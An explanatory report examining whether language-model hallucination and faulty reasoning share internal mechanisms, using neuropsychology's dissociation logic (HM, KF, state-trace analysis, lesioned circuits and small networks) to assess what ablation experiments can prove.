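# Do hallucination and faulty reasoning in language models share mechanisms? What dissociation arguments can show

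## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. Their answers read fluently even when they are wrong. Some wrong answers misstate a fact about the world, while others draw a conclusion that does not follow from the information in the question. Researchers often call both "hallucination", but it is an open question whether the two errors come from the same mechanism inside the model. Neuropsychologists have long faced a similar question about whether two human abilities depend on the same part of the brain, and they study it by examining which abilities brain damage impairs and which it spares. Experiments that switch off parts of a language model use the same approach.

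DeepSeek-V3 has made both kinds of error, hallucination and faulty reasoning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports asking the model for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three wrong dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, instead of 1. To give the right birthday, the model would need to have stored information about it during training, whereas counting the letters requires no stored fact about the world because the word is in the prompt.

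The rarer a subject is in the training data, the more likely a model is to make the first error by making something up about it, which *PhantomBench* (2026) describes as well established. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, for example.

Letter counting is a poor example of faulty reasoning, though, because a model receives text in chunks called tokens (here D, EEP, SEE and K) and never handles the separate letters. Syllogisms avoid this problem. "All sparrows are birds" and "some birds migrate" do not imply that some sparrows migrate, even if some do. An argument of the same form could start from "all penguins are birds" and "some birds fly", which are both true, and reach the false conclusion that some penguins fly. Language models have often judged such arguments valid. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes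 a model that worked through an invalid syllogism step by step and still accepted it, apparently because birds are obviously not cows. Psychologists call this effect belief bias, and its size depends heavily on the model. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares accuracy on syllogisms where logic and plausibility agree with accuracy where they conflict. Across 14 models, the gap was under 2 percentage points for the strongest and as much as 46.9 for weaker ones, so syllogisms this short are no longer much of a test for the best models.

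### Could one repair fix both?

A fix for either hallucination or faulty reasoning will help with the other only if the two share a cause. DeepSeek's R1 provides a small piece of evidence that they do not. R1, a reasoning model (one trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers), reliably counts one D in DEEPSEEK by spelling out the word letter by letter. But when Kalai and colleagues asked it for the title of Kalai's dissertation, it invented a title and dated the work 2005, four years after its actual date.

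That is one anecdote, and the wider evidence is mixed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which reasoning models hallucinated more than other models on fact-seeking tests. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the evidence as growing but disputed. It cites some work finding that training a model to imitate worked examples and then applying reinforcement learning reduces hallucination, while using either stage alone tends to increase it.

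Detectors raise the same issue. Most target either gaps in knowledge or failures of inference, but not both, according to *HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026). A common design is the probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether an answer is wrong. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations, then tested them on mathematics problems. The probes separated right from wrong solutions with an AUC of about 0.85 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

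This suggests a shared cause but does not establish one. On the smaller of the two models, a method that only measures how much the answer's meaning varies over repeated attempts also reached 0.85. The probes may therefore be detecting uncertainty, which can accompany errors with different causes.

Transfer from reasoning to factual tests is even harder to interpret. The detector in *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) was trained on multiple-choice reasoning tests and then identified true statements on four factual tests better than the two other trained detectors in the comparison. On three of the four, however, it did worse than choosing the option to which the model gave the highest probability (for example, 58 against 72 percent on news items). The reasoning tests also included school science questions, where a wrong answer may well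 be a factual mistake.

A probe's failure to transfer from factual questions to logic would also prove little. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) starts from the observation that probes trained on one set of fact questions often fail on another, and its improved probes reached an AUROC (the same measure as AUC) of only 0.57 to 0.68 on one unfamiliar set. If a probe cannot transfer between sets of fact questions, its failure on syllogisms does not show that the model processes logic in a different place. To find causes, an experimenter has to change something inside the model and measure the effect on both kinds of error.

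### What to call the two errors

Researchers tend to use the word "hallucination" for both faulty reasoning and invented facts, which partly assumes that the two are the same thing. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes logical mistakes as "often called hallucinations". The research paper behind that page, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), applies the word to a tendency to "invent facts in moments of uncertainty". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) objects to this usage. It treats systematic failures of reasoning as a different mechanism from arbitrary invention and calls it "unhelpful" to combine the two.

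"Hallucination" is an awkward metaphor because in psychiatry it means a sensory experience with no outside stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences, as Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) point out in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing false details without recognising them as false and without meaning to deceive. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* holds that language models behave like people who confabulate, in that both fill gaps and tend towards a coherent story, but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different.

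"Confabulation" is not a settled term either. *Confabulation* (2024) notes that many papers use it in place of "hallucination", and that those that define it give conflicting definitions. Farquhar and colleagues use it for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with the random seed. Their example is a model that sometimes names the right target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes the wrong one. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), a confabulation is an answer that stays wrong whatever one changes at the time of asking, which excludes the sotorasib case.

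Mathematics does not remove the difficulty. Zeng and colleagues represent the correct answer and the model's answer as points u* and u, write E[u] for the model's average answer, and split the error in two:

‖u* − u‖ ≤ ‖u* − E[u]‖ + ‖u − E[u]‖

They call the first term on the right data-driven and the second reasoning-driven, but the second term only measures scatter around the average. If a model gives three different dates for one birthday, the scatter among them would make the error count as partly reasoning-driven, even though no reasoning was involved.

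This report uses two narrower terms to avoid most of these problems. A *factual confabulation* is a false statement that a model presents as fact when the answer had to come from stored knowledge. A *logical error* is a conclusion that does not follow from premises the model was given or has stated correctly. The report uses "hallucination" only when discussing work that uses the term.

Some errors are hard to classify as either hallucination or faulty reasoning, so any test set needs to sort them carefully. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models on 2,925 questions and found hallucination rates from 2.5 to 37 percent in the setting that relied most on retrieval. Many of the wrong answers came from models that gave each relevant fact correctly when asked for it alone but failed when they had to compare those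 facts.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (32 in the often-studied Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer uses the current vectors to compute an update, which it adds to the vector. The running total is called the *residual stream*, and two kinds of component read from it and add to it. *Attention heads* move information between positions, so a head at the last word of a question can fetch material from the premises a few lines earlier. *Feed-forward neurons* work at one position at a time. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the vector there and, when active, adds a fixed vector of its own to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text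 and repeats the process. This layout alone does not establish that heads do the reasoning and neurons store the facts, though it may suggest that.

An *ablation* disables one component of a model while the model runs. A *component* can be a layer, a head, a neuron or a direction in activation space (a particular pattern across the numbers in the vector), as long as one can intervene on it separately. The experimenter first measures how often the model answers a set of questions correctly, then runs the same questions again, replacing the component's output with zeros or with its average over many other texts before later layers receive it. If accuracy falls from, say, 90 to 60 percent, the component was contributing something that those questions need. The model's stored weights do not change, so the experimenter can restore the component and test another on the same questions. A fall in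 accuracy shows only that a component helps produce right answers; to show that it produces wrong ones, the experimenter needs an ablation that makes the errors rarer.

### Three meanings of "shared mechanism"

In the most literal sense, two errors share a mechanism if the same components produce both. For example, a small group of neurons might favour whatever continuation sounds most plausible. It would push the model towards a definite date rather than "I don't know" on the birthday question, and towards the believable verdict about sparrows on the syllogism. Silencing those neurons would then reduce both errors, so an ablation could reveal the shared mechanism.

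Another possibility is that the same computation runs in two places. One group of neurons might favour plausible dates while another, some layers higher, uses the same computation to favour believable conclusions. Removing one group would leave the other's errors in place, so an ablation study would identify two separate sets of components, and anyone fixing the model by editing neurons would have to edit both. But a researcher who understood how one group produces its errors would also understand how the other does.

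Or the two errors might share a cause in training. Kalai and colleagues argue for something like this. They compare generating text with an easier job, sorting valid statements from erroneous ones, and prove that a model which would do the easier job badly must also generate errors:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of generated text that is erroneous, and err_iiv is the error rate at sorting statements into valid and erroneous ("is it valid?"). |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to erroneous ones, which is small for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures how miscalibrated the model's probabilities are, and it is usually small after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

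This bound applies to errors about both birthdays and letter counts, but for different reasons. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training data appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong right after pretraining. Letter counts do follow a pattern, but DeepSeek-V3 had fitted it badly. So even here the cause they share is rather abstract.

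The way models are graded is a more concrete candidate. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing scores better on average than abstaining. These nine include tests of mathematics and programming as well as knowledge. The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, or 9 points at a threshold of 0.9. This should discourage models from inventing birthdays, but it would discourage invalid conclusions only as far as a model's confidence drops when its reasoning goes wrong.

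Ablation directly tests only the first meaning, the sharing of components. It is performed on a trained network, which is not enough on its own to determine how training shaped that network. The same training pressure could produce errors in two separate sets of neurons, or two unrelated pressures could produce errors in the same set. Two separate sets of components could also compute the same thing, so showing that their computations differ requires working out what each set does.

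### The comparison with brain damage

Neurologists draw inferences of this sort from patients. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence from global aphasia, a near-total loss of the ability to produce or understand language, typically caused by a stroke. Some people with aphasia this severe can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. If arithmetic depended on the damaged language areas, they should have lost it too. The argument is stronger when other patients show the reverse pattern, which completes a *double dissociation*. In a language model, ablation takes the place of the stroke, and the two abilities to compare are recalling facts and drawing valid conclusions. The experimenter has an advantage over the neurologist, because strokes cross anatomical boundaries and no two patients have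 the same brain. But the brain evidence also includes scans of healthy people, which show the language areas active for sentences and not for arithmetic. Mahowald and colleagues conjecture that a model with humanlike use of language might also need specialised parts. Finding such parts in a transformer is complicated because all its components write to one residual stream, so removing a single head changes the input of every layer above it.

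## What single and double dissociations show

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, in a discussion of the temporal lobes, which lie at the sides of the brain. Damage to both lobes impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. As Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* (2010), this finding leaves open whether visual discrimination also depends on other brain areas and whether the temporal lobes also serve other abilities.

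Teuber took both questions seriously because of experiments on rats that Karl Lashley had described in 1930. Rats lost the habit of choosing by brightness only when Lashley destroyed the visual cortex, but they lost a maze habit after damage to that area or to any other area of the same size. Destroying more than 15 percent of the cortex, anywhere, seriously disturbed how rats ran a complex maze, while a simpler maze habit survived the loss of as much as 50 percent. A rat that had lost 30 percent would therefore fail the complex maze and still run the simple one, but this would be poor evidence that the two mazes depend on different tissue.

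### Teuber's argument

Suppose that patient A, who has temporal damage, does badly at telling objects apart by sight but normally at telling them apart by touch. This is a single dissociation. It could mean that the temporal lobes serve sight and not touch, but Teuber objected that visual discrimination might merely be "more vulnerable to temporal lesions". Both abilities might use the temporal lobes, with touch needing less of them, much as the simple maze needs less cortex.

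A second patient, B, has damage elsewhere and does badly by touch but normally by sight. A's poor performance by sight suggests that visual discrimination depends on an area that includes the site of A's damage, and B's normal performance by sight suggests that this area does not extend to the site of B's damage. B's poor performance by touch counts against the idea that touch is simply harder to damage than sight. The most natural remaining explanation for A's normal performance by touch is that touch does not use the tissue A lost. The same argument in reverse suggests that the tissue B lost serves touch and not sight.

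Teuber said that "conclusive proof" requires this kind of evidence, which was too strong. Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that the conclusion does not follow logically, and later called the argument pragmatic "but no less valuable for that". Neuropsychologists more interested in the mind than the brain also dropped Teuber's condition that the two patients have damage in different places. Experimenters can easily restore that condition in a language model because they choose which component to ablate.

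### Two patients and a theory of memory

The best-known use of this reasoning concerns memory. In the 1960s many psychologists thought that information passes from the senses into a small short-term store and then into long-term memory. Baddeley (2021), in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, calls this the "modal model". If this model is right, damage to the short-term store should also stop new long-term memories from forming, because information can reach long-term memory only through that store.

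In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes from a patient known as HM to treat severe epilepsy. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes a man who could not name anything he had eaten at lunch half an hour earlier. His mother had to tell him where the lawn mower was even if he had used it the day before. His IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation, but his memory quotient, a similar score for memory, was only 67. When asked to learn word pairs, he got none of the hard ones right, even with practice. Yet he could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, which is normal. The serial model explains this easily if the surgery spared the short-term store and destroyed something that comes after it.

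KF, a 28-year-old man who had fractured the left side of his skull in a motorcycle accident, showed the reverse pattern. Warrington and Shallice (1969), in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory*, found that he could reliably repeat only one digit and often failed at two. But he scored 14.5 on the word-pair test that HM had failed, well within the normal range for healthy people in their twenties, who averaged 15.72. He learned a list of ten words in seven attempts, compared with an average of nine for healthy people, and could still recall seven of the words two months later.

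A poor digit span can have causes other than poor memory, so Warrington and Shallice also had to rule out simpler explanations. To check whether KF was mishearing the digits, they read out lists of 20 numbers or letters, one per second, and asked him to tap whenever he heard a particular one. He made two errors in eight lists. To check whether he had trouble speaking, they asked him to point to the digits on a card instead, but this did not help. With strings of four digits, he got 33 of 80 right by pointing and 37 of 80 by speaking.

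When Elizabeth Warrington first told Tim Shallice about KF, he replied that such a patient "was theoretically impossible". If everything enters long-term memory through the short-term store, KF should have struggled to learn anything. HM repeated digits normally but could not learn word pairs. This rules out an explanation that KF's scores alone would allow, namely that learning the pairs simply takes less of a single memory capacity than repeating digits does.

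Psychologists moved towards models in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the store for heard words. Davies says the evidence "shifted the balance of support", which seems about right. A determined defender of the serial model could still reply that a store with room for one word is enough to pass words along one at a time.

The case also supports a narrower claim than "short-term memory is separate from long-term memory". KF correctly repeated 12 of 20 two-digit strings when he heard them but 19 of 20 when he saw them, so his trouble was mostly with heard material. A later patient with a similar deficit, PV, learned pairs of words in her native Italian at a normal rate, but she had learned none of eight Russian words by the time healthy people had learned them all. Baddeley takes this to show that the short-term store helps people learn the sounds of new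 words. Tests using only familiar words would have made PV's long-term learning look intact, so a claim that damage "spares" an ability should cover only the kinds of material tested.

### One resource can look like two

Shallice also described how two opposite single dissociations can arise from one system. Nobody would propose separate reading systems for a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, because rare words are just harder. Shallice calls this kind of dissociation a *resource artefact*, meaning that the two tasks depend to different degrees on one shared resource. The resource is whatever a component supplies, and damage reduces the amount. As the amount shrinks, the score on a task may stay level or fall, but it never rises.

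Two tasks that share a mechanism can still show a double dissociation, because which task is harder can change with the amount of damage. This can happen if performance on one task falls steadily while performance on the other stays level at first and then collapses. Suppose a language model uses the same pool of interchangeable attention heads to judge syllogisms (Task I) and to recall birthdays (Task II), and an experimenter silences d of them. Birthday recall scores 100 − 8d. Syllogism accuracy stays at 100 up to d = 5, then falls in a straight line to 0 at d = 8.

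| Heads silenced (d) | Task I: syllogisms | Task II: birthdays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 76 |
| 5 | 100 | 60 |
| 6 | 67 | 52 |
| 7 | 33 | 44 |
| 8 | 0 | 36 |

Suppose an experimenter silences three heads in the early layers, restores them, and then silences eight others in the later layers. The first ablation (case A) leaves performance on syllogisms perfect but damages performance on birthdays. The second (case B) destroys performance on syllogisms and leaves the birthday score at 36. The heads are interchangeable, and the results differ only because of how many were silenced, so they don't show that the early heads store facts and the later ones do logic. Teuber's requirement of two separate sites doesn't prevent this mistake, because the site of the damage makes no difference here, just as it made none in Lashley's maze-running rats.

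Comparing the cases with each other exposes the artefact. A scores higher than B on both syllogisms (100 to 0) and birthdays (76 to 36). B does better on birthdays than on syllogisms, but B's birthday recall is not spared relative to A's.

In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, a study of damage to small artificial neural networks, Bullinaria (2005) calls such double dissociations "rather easily obtainable". Shallice's summary of his own work, *Precis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (1991), lists resource differences and pre-injury differences between patients among several possible artefacts. Ablation avoids the problem of pre-injury differences but not that of resource differences.

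### Comparing cases instead of tasks

Davies gives two definitions, both drawn from Shallice's analysis, that make the difference exact:

- **DD1:** case A performs Task I significantly better than Task II, and case B performs Task II significantly better than Task I.
- **DD2:** case A performs Task I significantly better than case B does, and case B performs Task II significantly better than case A does.

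The heads example satisfies DD1 and fails DD2. When a result satisfies both, it is a double dissociation with a *crossover*.

A short proof shows why one resource can never produce DD2. Let r_A and r_B be the amounts of the resource left in the two cases, and let f(r) and g(r) be the scores on Task I and Task II, neither of which ever falls as r grows. If A beats B on Task I, then

f(r_A) > f(r_B), so r_A > r_B, and therefore g(r_A) ≥ g(r_B).

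So B cannot beat A on Task II. The proof assumes that there is only one resource and that having more of it never lowers performance. It does not depend on how steep the curves are, where they bend, or which task is harder.

HM and KF pass this test. HM repeated six digits to KF's one or two, and KF learned word pairs that HM could not.

Another advantage of DD2 for research on language models is that it never compares scores on different tasks, as DD1 does. A model that gets 80 percent of syllogisms and 60 percent of birthdays right isn't necessarily better at logic than at recalling facts, since the birthdays may just have been obscure. DD2 only compares the ablated models with each other, on the same syllogisms and on the same birthdays.

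Neuropsychologists have often used a different safeguard, requiring each patient to score within the normal range on one task and below it on the other. Shallice calls this a "classical" dissociation. Patients can meet this requirement without providing strong evidence of a crossover. Suppose the normal range starts at 70. Patient A scores 100 on Task I and 69 on Task II, and patient B scores 20 and 71. Both dissociations are classical, but the only evidence for a crossover is a two-point difference on Task II, which could easily be chance. If the true scores on Task II are equal, a single resource is enough to explain both patients' results.

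The same cut-off can make two nearly equal scores from one patient look like a dissociation. If the limit is 2 standard deviations below average, someone who scores 2.1 below on one task and 1.9 below on another would count as impaired on the first and normal on the second. John Crawford and colleagues therefore proposed in 2003 that a dissociation should also require a significant difference between the patient's two scores. Their test puts both scores on a common scale and measures how unusual the gap would be among healthy people. If scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.5 in healthy people, the gaps between them have a standard deviation of 1, so this patient's gap of 0.2 is not unusual.

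Crawford and Garthwaite (2005), in *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies*, used simulations to test how much this matters. The older criteria often found dissociations in healthy people, while the criteria with the extra requirement seldom did. For simulated patients with equal deficits on both tasks, the older criteria did even worse, with what Crawford and Garthwaite call "very high" rates of false dissociations, while the stricter criteria had acceptable rates. The extra requirement makes each single dissociation more trustworthy, but it does not turn DD1 into DD2. Even if the gaps of 24 and 36 points in the heads example were both highly significant, one pool of heads would still explain them.

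### Putting every condition on one plot

Two cases are weak evidence, and an experimenter who can ablate a model at will has no reason to stop at two. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. They proposed that psychologists look instead for a *reversed association*, which takes more conditions to detect.

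The idea is easiest to see on a *state-trace plot*, which has the score on one task on the horizontal axis and the score on the other on the vertical axis. Each condition, such as an ablation, is one point. Suppose that a single hidden variable determines the scores on both tasks, and that its effect on each is monotonic, meaning that each score moves in only one direction as the variable increases. All the points must then lie on one curve that only rises or only falls. The six rows of the table above lie on a rising curve, despite the double dissociation among them.

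Now take three ablations with these scores:

| Ablation | Birthdays | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 50 |
| Q | 70 | 85 |
| R | 90 | 60 |

From P to Q, both scores rise. From Q to R, the birthday score rises and the syllogism score falls. The points on the plot therefore go up and then down, so no curve that only rises or only falls can pass through all three. In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) define this pattern, a reversed association, as one pair of conditions in which scores on the two tasks change in the same direction and another pair in which they change in opposite directions.

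Q and R already form a crossover, but P is also needed because some variables help one task and hurt another. Imagine an ablation that makes a model more willing to commit to a definite answer. The model might get more birthdays right, because it stops declining to answer, and more syllogisms wrong, because it stops saying that nothing follows. Two settings of that one variable would produce a crossover, and their points would lie on a falling curve. The third condition rules out this explanation. Kadlec and van Rooij agree that a crossover is enough when the variable is a resource and more of it never hurts either task. That assumption may not hold for ablations of language models, because removing a component can improve a score.

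With a resource of that kind, the crossover test and the plot are equivalent. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, prove that results fit a single variable with monotonic effects if and only if no two conditions cross over. (They use "double dissociation" for what Davies calls DD2.) One direction of the proof uses the sum of the two scores in each condition. If no pair of conditions crosses over, neither score ever falls as this total rises, so the total can serve as the single variable. In the table of silenced heads, the totals are 200, 176, 160, 119, 77 and 36, and neither score rises as the total falls.

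The plot uses only the order of the scores. *An R package for state-trace analysis* presents this as an advantage over other methods when scores have a floor and a ceiling, as accuracy does. If a model scores 100 percent on syllogisms both before and after an ablation, the ablation may have caused damage too small to lower the score. Comparing the sizes of two drops would then wrongly suggest selective sparing. The plot avoids this error, but it still needs enough questions per condition to distinguish a real reversal from noise.

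Newell and Dunn (2008), in *Dimensions in data*, wanted psychologists to adopt state-trace analysis widely, and researchers have since used it to argue against theories with more than one process. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, applied it to published experiments, including 28 studies of how people learn categories, and concluded that much of the evidence for two learning systems disappears. Ashby and Bamber object that those studies had reported single dissociations, which are consistent with a single rising curve. In the first two rows of the table, for example, recall drops from 100 to 76 while syllogisms stay at 100, and one curve fits both points. Ashby and Bamber seem to be right that the dissociations have not disappeared. But a single dissociation that also fits one variable was never strong evidence for two systems,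 so their objection weakens Stephens, Matzke and Hayes's conclusion less than it appears to.

A reversed association rules out a single-variable explanation only if the variable's effects are monotonic, and some are not. In one standard model of category learning, accuracy on one kind of task keeps rising as the learner pays more attention to a particular feature, while accuracy on another kind peaks when attention is evenly split and then declines, so varying attention alone produces a reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij construct a similar case from two linked processes. The first adds p to the task score and the second adds −p², so the score, p − p², rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls. This example refutes Dunn and Kirsner's claim that a reversed association requires independent processes.

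The plot also doesn't show how many systems there are. Ashby and Bamber illustrate this with a cannonball. Its maximum height, flight time and range all depend on two variables, its initial upward and horizontal speeds. One observer might describe the flight as a single process governed by Newton's laws, and another as two processes, one that sets the initial speed and one that sets the direction. Both descriptions fit the measurements equally well. Dunn, who helped develop the method, agrees that it cannot distinguish several variables within one system from variables in several systems. Some architectures without separate systems also produce a crossover.

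### Why losing both abilities proves little

Dissociations are used to show that two abilities are separate. The obvious evidence that factual confabulation and logical error share a mechanism is an *association*, in which damage impairs both abilities, but this is the weakest of the patterns.

A single injury can impair abilities that share no component, because it can damage several neighbouring components at once. KF could not reliably repeat two digits, spelled at the level of a six-year-old and had difficulty with fine movements of his right hand. His injury to the left side of the brain could have affected separate components for each ability, so it would be rash to conclude that digit span, spelling and finger movements share one. Davies notes that neuropsychologists usually give associations less weight than dissociations for this reason.

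Patients with smaller or different injuries can sometimes show which part of a larger injury caused a deficit. HM's surgeon removed the hippocampus and also the uncus and amygdala, which lie just in front of it, so HM's case alone could not show which of them new memories require. Scoville and Milner therefore tested nine other patients. All the patients whose operations had damaged the hippocampus on both sides had some memory loss. One woman had lost only the uncus and amygdala on both sides, and her memory quotient was 125. Without her case, the amygdala would have looked as important as the hippocampus.

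Damage may also have a general effect. Teuber raised the possibility that any large enough lesion of the cortex does two kinds of harm, one that depends on its location and one that depends on its size. In a language model, ablating a whole layer might lower accuracy on both birthdays and syllogisms because the model can no longer process the question properly. Testing a third task partly guards against mistaking this general harm for a specific one. If the same ablation also stops the model from copying a sentence, the joint loss is almost no evidence about facts and logic in particular.

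An experimenter can then divide the layer's heads and neurons into smaller groups and ablate each group separately. If ablating one group impairs recall of birthdays and ablating another impairs syllogisms, the original association came from two components in the same layer. If the two abilities keep failing together while copying still works, a shared component becomes more plausible with each division. But a finer division, or one along different lines, might still separate them.

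## Why a double dissociation does not prove separate systems

A crossover rules out a single shared resource, provided that having more of the resource never lowers performance. But the two tasks can still share parts in other ways. *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) gives the example of food allergies. One person is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns. The same system digests both foods, with presumably only small chemical differences late in the process, but an investigator who knew nothing about anatomy might conclude from these two people that each food has its own system.

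In this example the two tasks share all their components except one tiny one specific to each. Damage to the shared components impairs both tasks, but damage to one of the tiny components can make one task impossible and leave the other unaffected. The double dissociation shows that each task has some component of its own, but not how much the tasks share.

### Tasks that share every part

A double dissociation can also arise when neither task has any component of its own. Chater imagines one athlete who has blisters from throwing the javelin but can still put the shot, and another who has blisters from putting the shot but can still throw the javelin. Both sports use the whole hand, but they press on different parts of it.

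Davies describes the same structure in terms of two modules, M1 and M2. (A module, in this loose sense, is a component that makes a somewhat independent contribution to the whole.) Suppose that a language model needs both modules to recall birthdays and both to judge syllogisms, but that birthdays depend more on M1 and syllogisms more on M2. It might score as follows:

| State of the model | Birthdays | Syllogisms |
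|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 100 | 100 |
| M1 at half strength | 40 | 90 |
| M2 at half strength | 90 | 40 |
| M1 removed | 0 | 0 |
| M2 removed | 0 | 0 |

The two half-strength rows form a crossover. The proof that one resource can't produce a crossover doesn't apply here, because there are two resources. Removing either module completely would show that the tasks don't use separate systems, since both tasks then fail.

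Complete removal would not help with another of Chater's examples, which compares writing on a blackboard with picking fruit. People normally do both standing up, with the right hand. Someone who injures the right hand can no longer write on the board but can pick fruit with the left. Someone who injures both legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. The two tasks normally use the same parts to the same degree, and only the back-up strategies differ. Language models also have back-up routes, so an ablation study could produce the same pattern.

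A double dissociation can occur in a system that has no distinct parts. Shallice's example is damage to vision that leaves a blind spot. One patient might see perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and another the reverse. The cells handling 9 degrees and those handling 15 still belong to the same system, because the visual field is continuous. If a language model stored facts in a similarly continuous way, one ablation might remove the birthdays of physicists and another those of painters, even though the model had only one memory system.

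### A circuit whose parts are known

Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, tested the inference on a system they already understood, a flip-flop, which is a simple circuit that stores one bit of computer memory. They simulated damage to its wires and logic gates, one fault at a time. A control signal switches the circuit between two tasks. In repetition, it copies a stream of *a*s and *b*s as they arrive. In rehearsal, it holds one letter and ignores later ones.

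Five lesions abolished repetition and spared rehearsal, nine did the reverse, and 16 disrupted both. The circuit consists of seven logic gates, each of which performs a very simple operation, such as outputting 1 only when both its inputs are 1. The gates form two larger groups, one that admits or blocks the input and one that holds the current value, but both tasks use both groups. The circuit has no repetition module, no rehearsal module and nothing that chooses between them, although the lesion results seem to suggest all three.

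The errors show how this can happen. All five lesions that abolished only repetition made the circuit stick on *b* once a *b* had arrived. A stuck circuit can't copy a changing stream, but it can still hold one letter, which is all rehearsal requires. After the nine lesions that abolished only rehearsal, the circuit copied the stream correctly but could hold only one particular letter, whatever the input had been.

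Measuring the amount of damage does not help either. Damage can turn a gate with two inputs into any of the 16 possible gates. Two of these gates may give the wrong output equally often but affect the tasks very differently, so the damage isn't simply the loss of some of a resource.

The seven-gate circuit shows that the inference from a double dissociation to separate systems can fail even when a system is made of distinct parts, because the parts need not correspond to the tasks. Recalling a fact and drawing a conclusion are tasks that a language model performs as a whole. Its components may do smaller jobs, such as copying a name from earlier in the text, that contribute to both. The circuit is, however, much simpler than a brain or a language model, and each lesion damages a large share of it.

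### When single units act as modules

Artificial neural networks are a closer comparison. *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (Bullinaria and Chater, 1993) trained small networks on a rule with exceptions. A typical network had 8 inputs, 8 outputs and a layer of 16 hidden units between them. For 224 of the 256 possible patterns of 0s and 1s, the correct output was a copy of the input. The other 32 patterns began with four 1s or four 0s, and for these the network had to flip the last three digits, so that 11110000 became 11110111.

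They then damaged the trained network in various ways and counted the errors:

| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| All connection strengths rescaled equally | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| One hidden unit removed | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| A different hidden unit removed | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One connection removed | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| A different connection removed | 41.5% | 0.0% |

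The last two rows show a crossover, with each row produced by removing a single connection from a network that was not built with separate parts for the rule and the exceptions. The network had twice as many hidden units as the task required, but a few units and connections could still change the output on their own. Bullinaria and Chater found that these units and connections had no identifiable function. Bullinaria later described single units in such small networks as acting like modules in their own right.

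Bullinaria and Chater also found that standard significance tests can be badly misleading here. They compared errors on the rule and on the exceptions in untrained networks with random connection strengths. In 10,000 comparisons, about one should have reached p ≤ 0.0001, but 85 did. The likely reason is that errors on similar patterns tend to occur together, while the test treats each error as independent. Batches of similar questions could cause the same problem in tests of a language model.

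In 1995 the same two researchers reported that as they added hidden units, networks stopped losing the rule while keeping the exceptions. Only single dissociations remained, in which the networks lost the exceptions first. Bullinaria explains this using a network that learned to read words aloud. Training it on "dint" also improved its reading of "tint", because both require the same adjustments, while training it on "pint" made its reading of "tint" worse. Regular items therefore reinforce one another, so the network learns them sooner and loses them only after more damage.

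To judge whether a network is large enough to avoid these artefacts, Bullinaria compares the contribution of each hidden unit with the total reaching an output:

C = c_ij / Σ_k c_ik

Here c_ij is what hidden unit j contributes to output i, and the sum covers all the hidden units. If C is far below 1 for every unit, no single unit matters much. In one of Bullinaria's networks, many individual contributions exceeded the total when there were 30 hidden units, because the contributions largely cancelled out, but very few did when there were 100. Bullinaria concludes that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of units. Language models are vastly larger, but a single neuron may still have a large influence on a particular answer.

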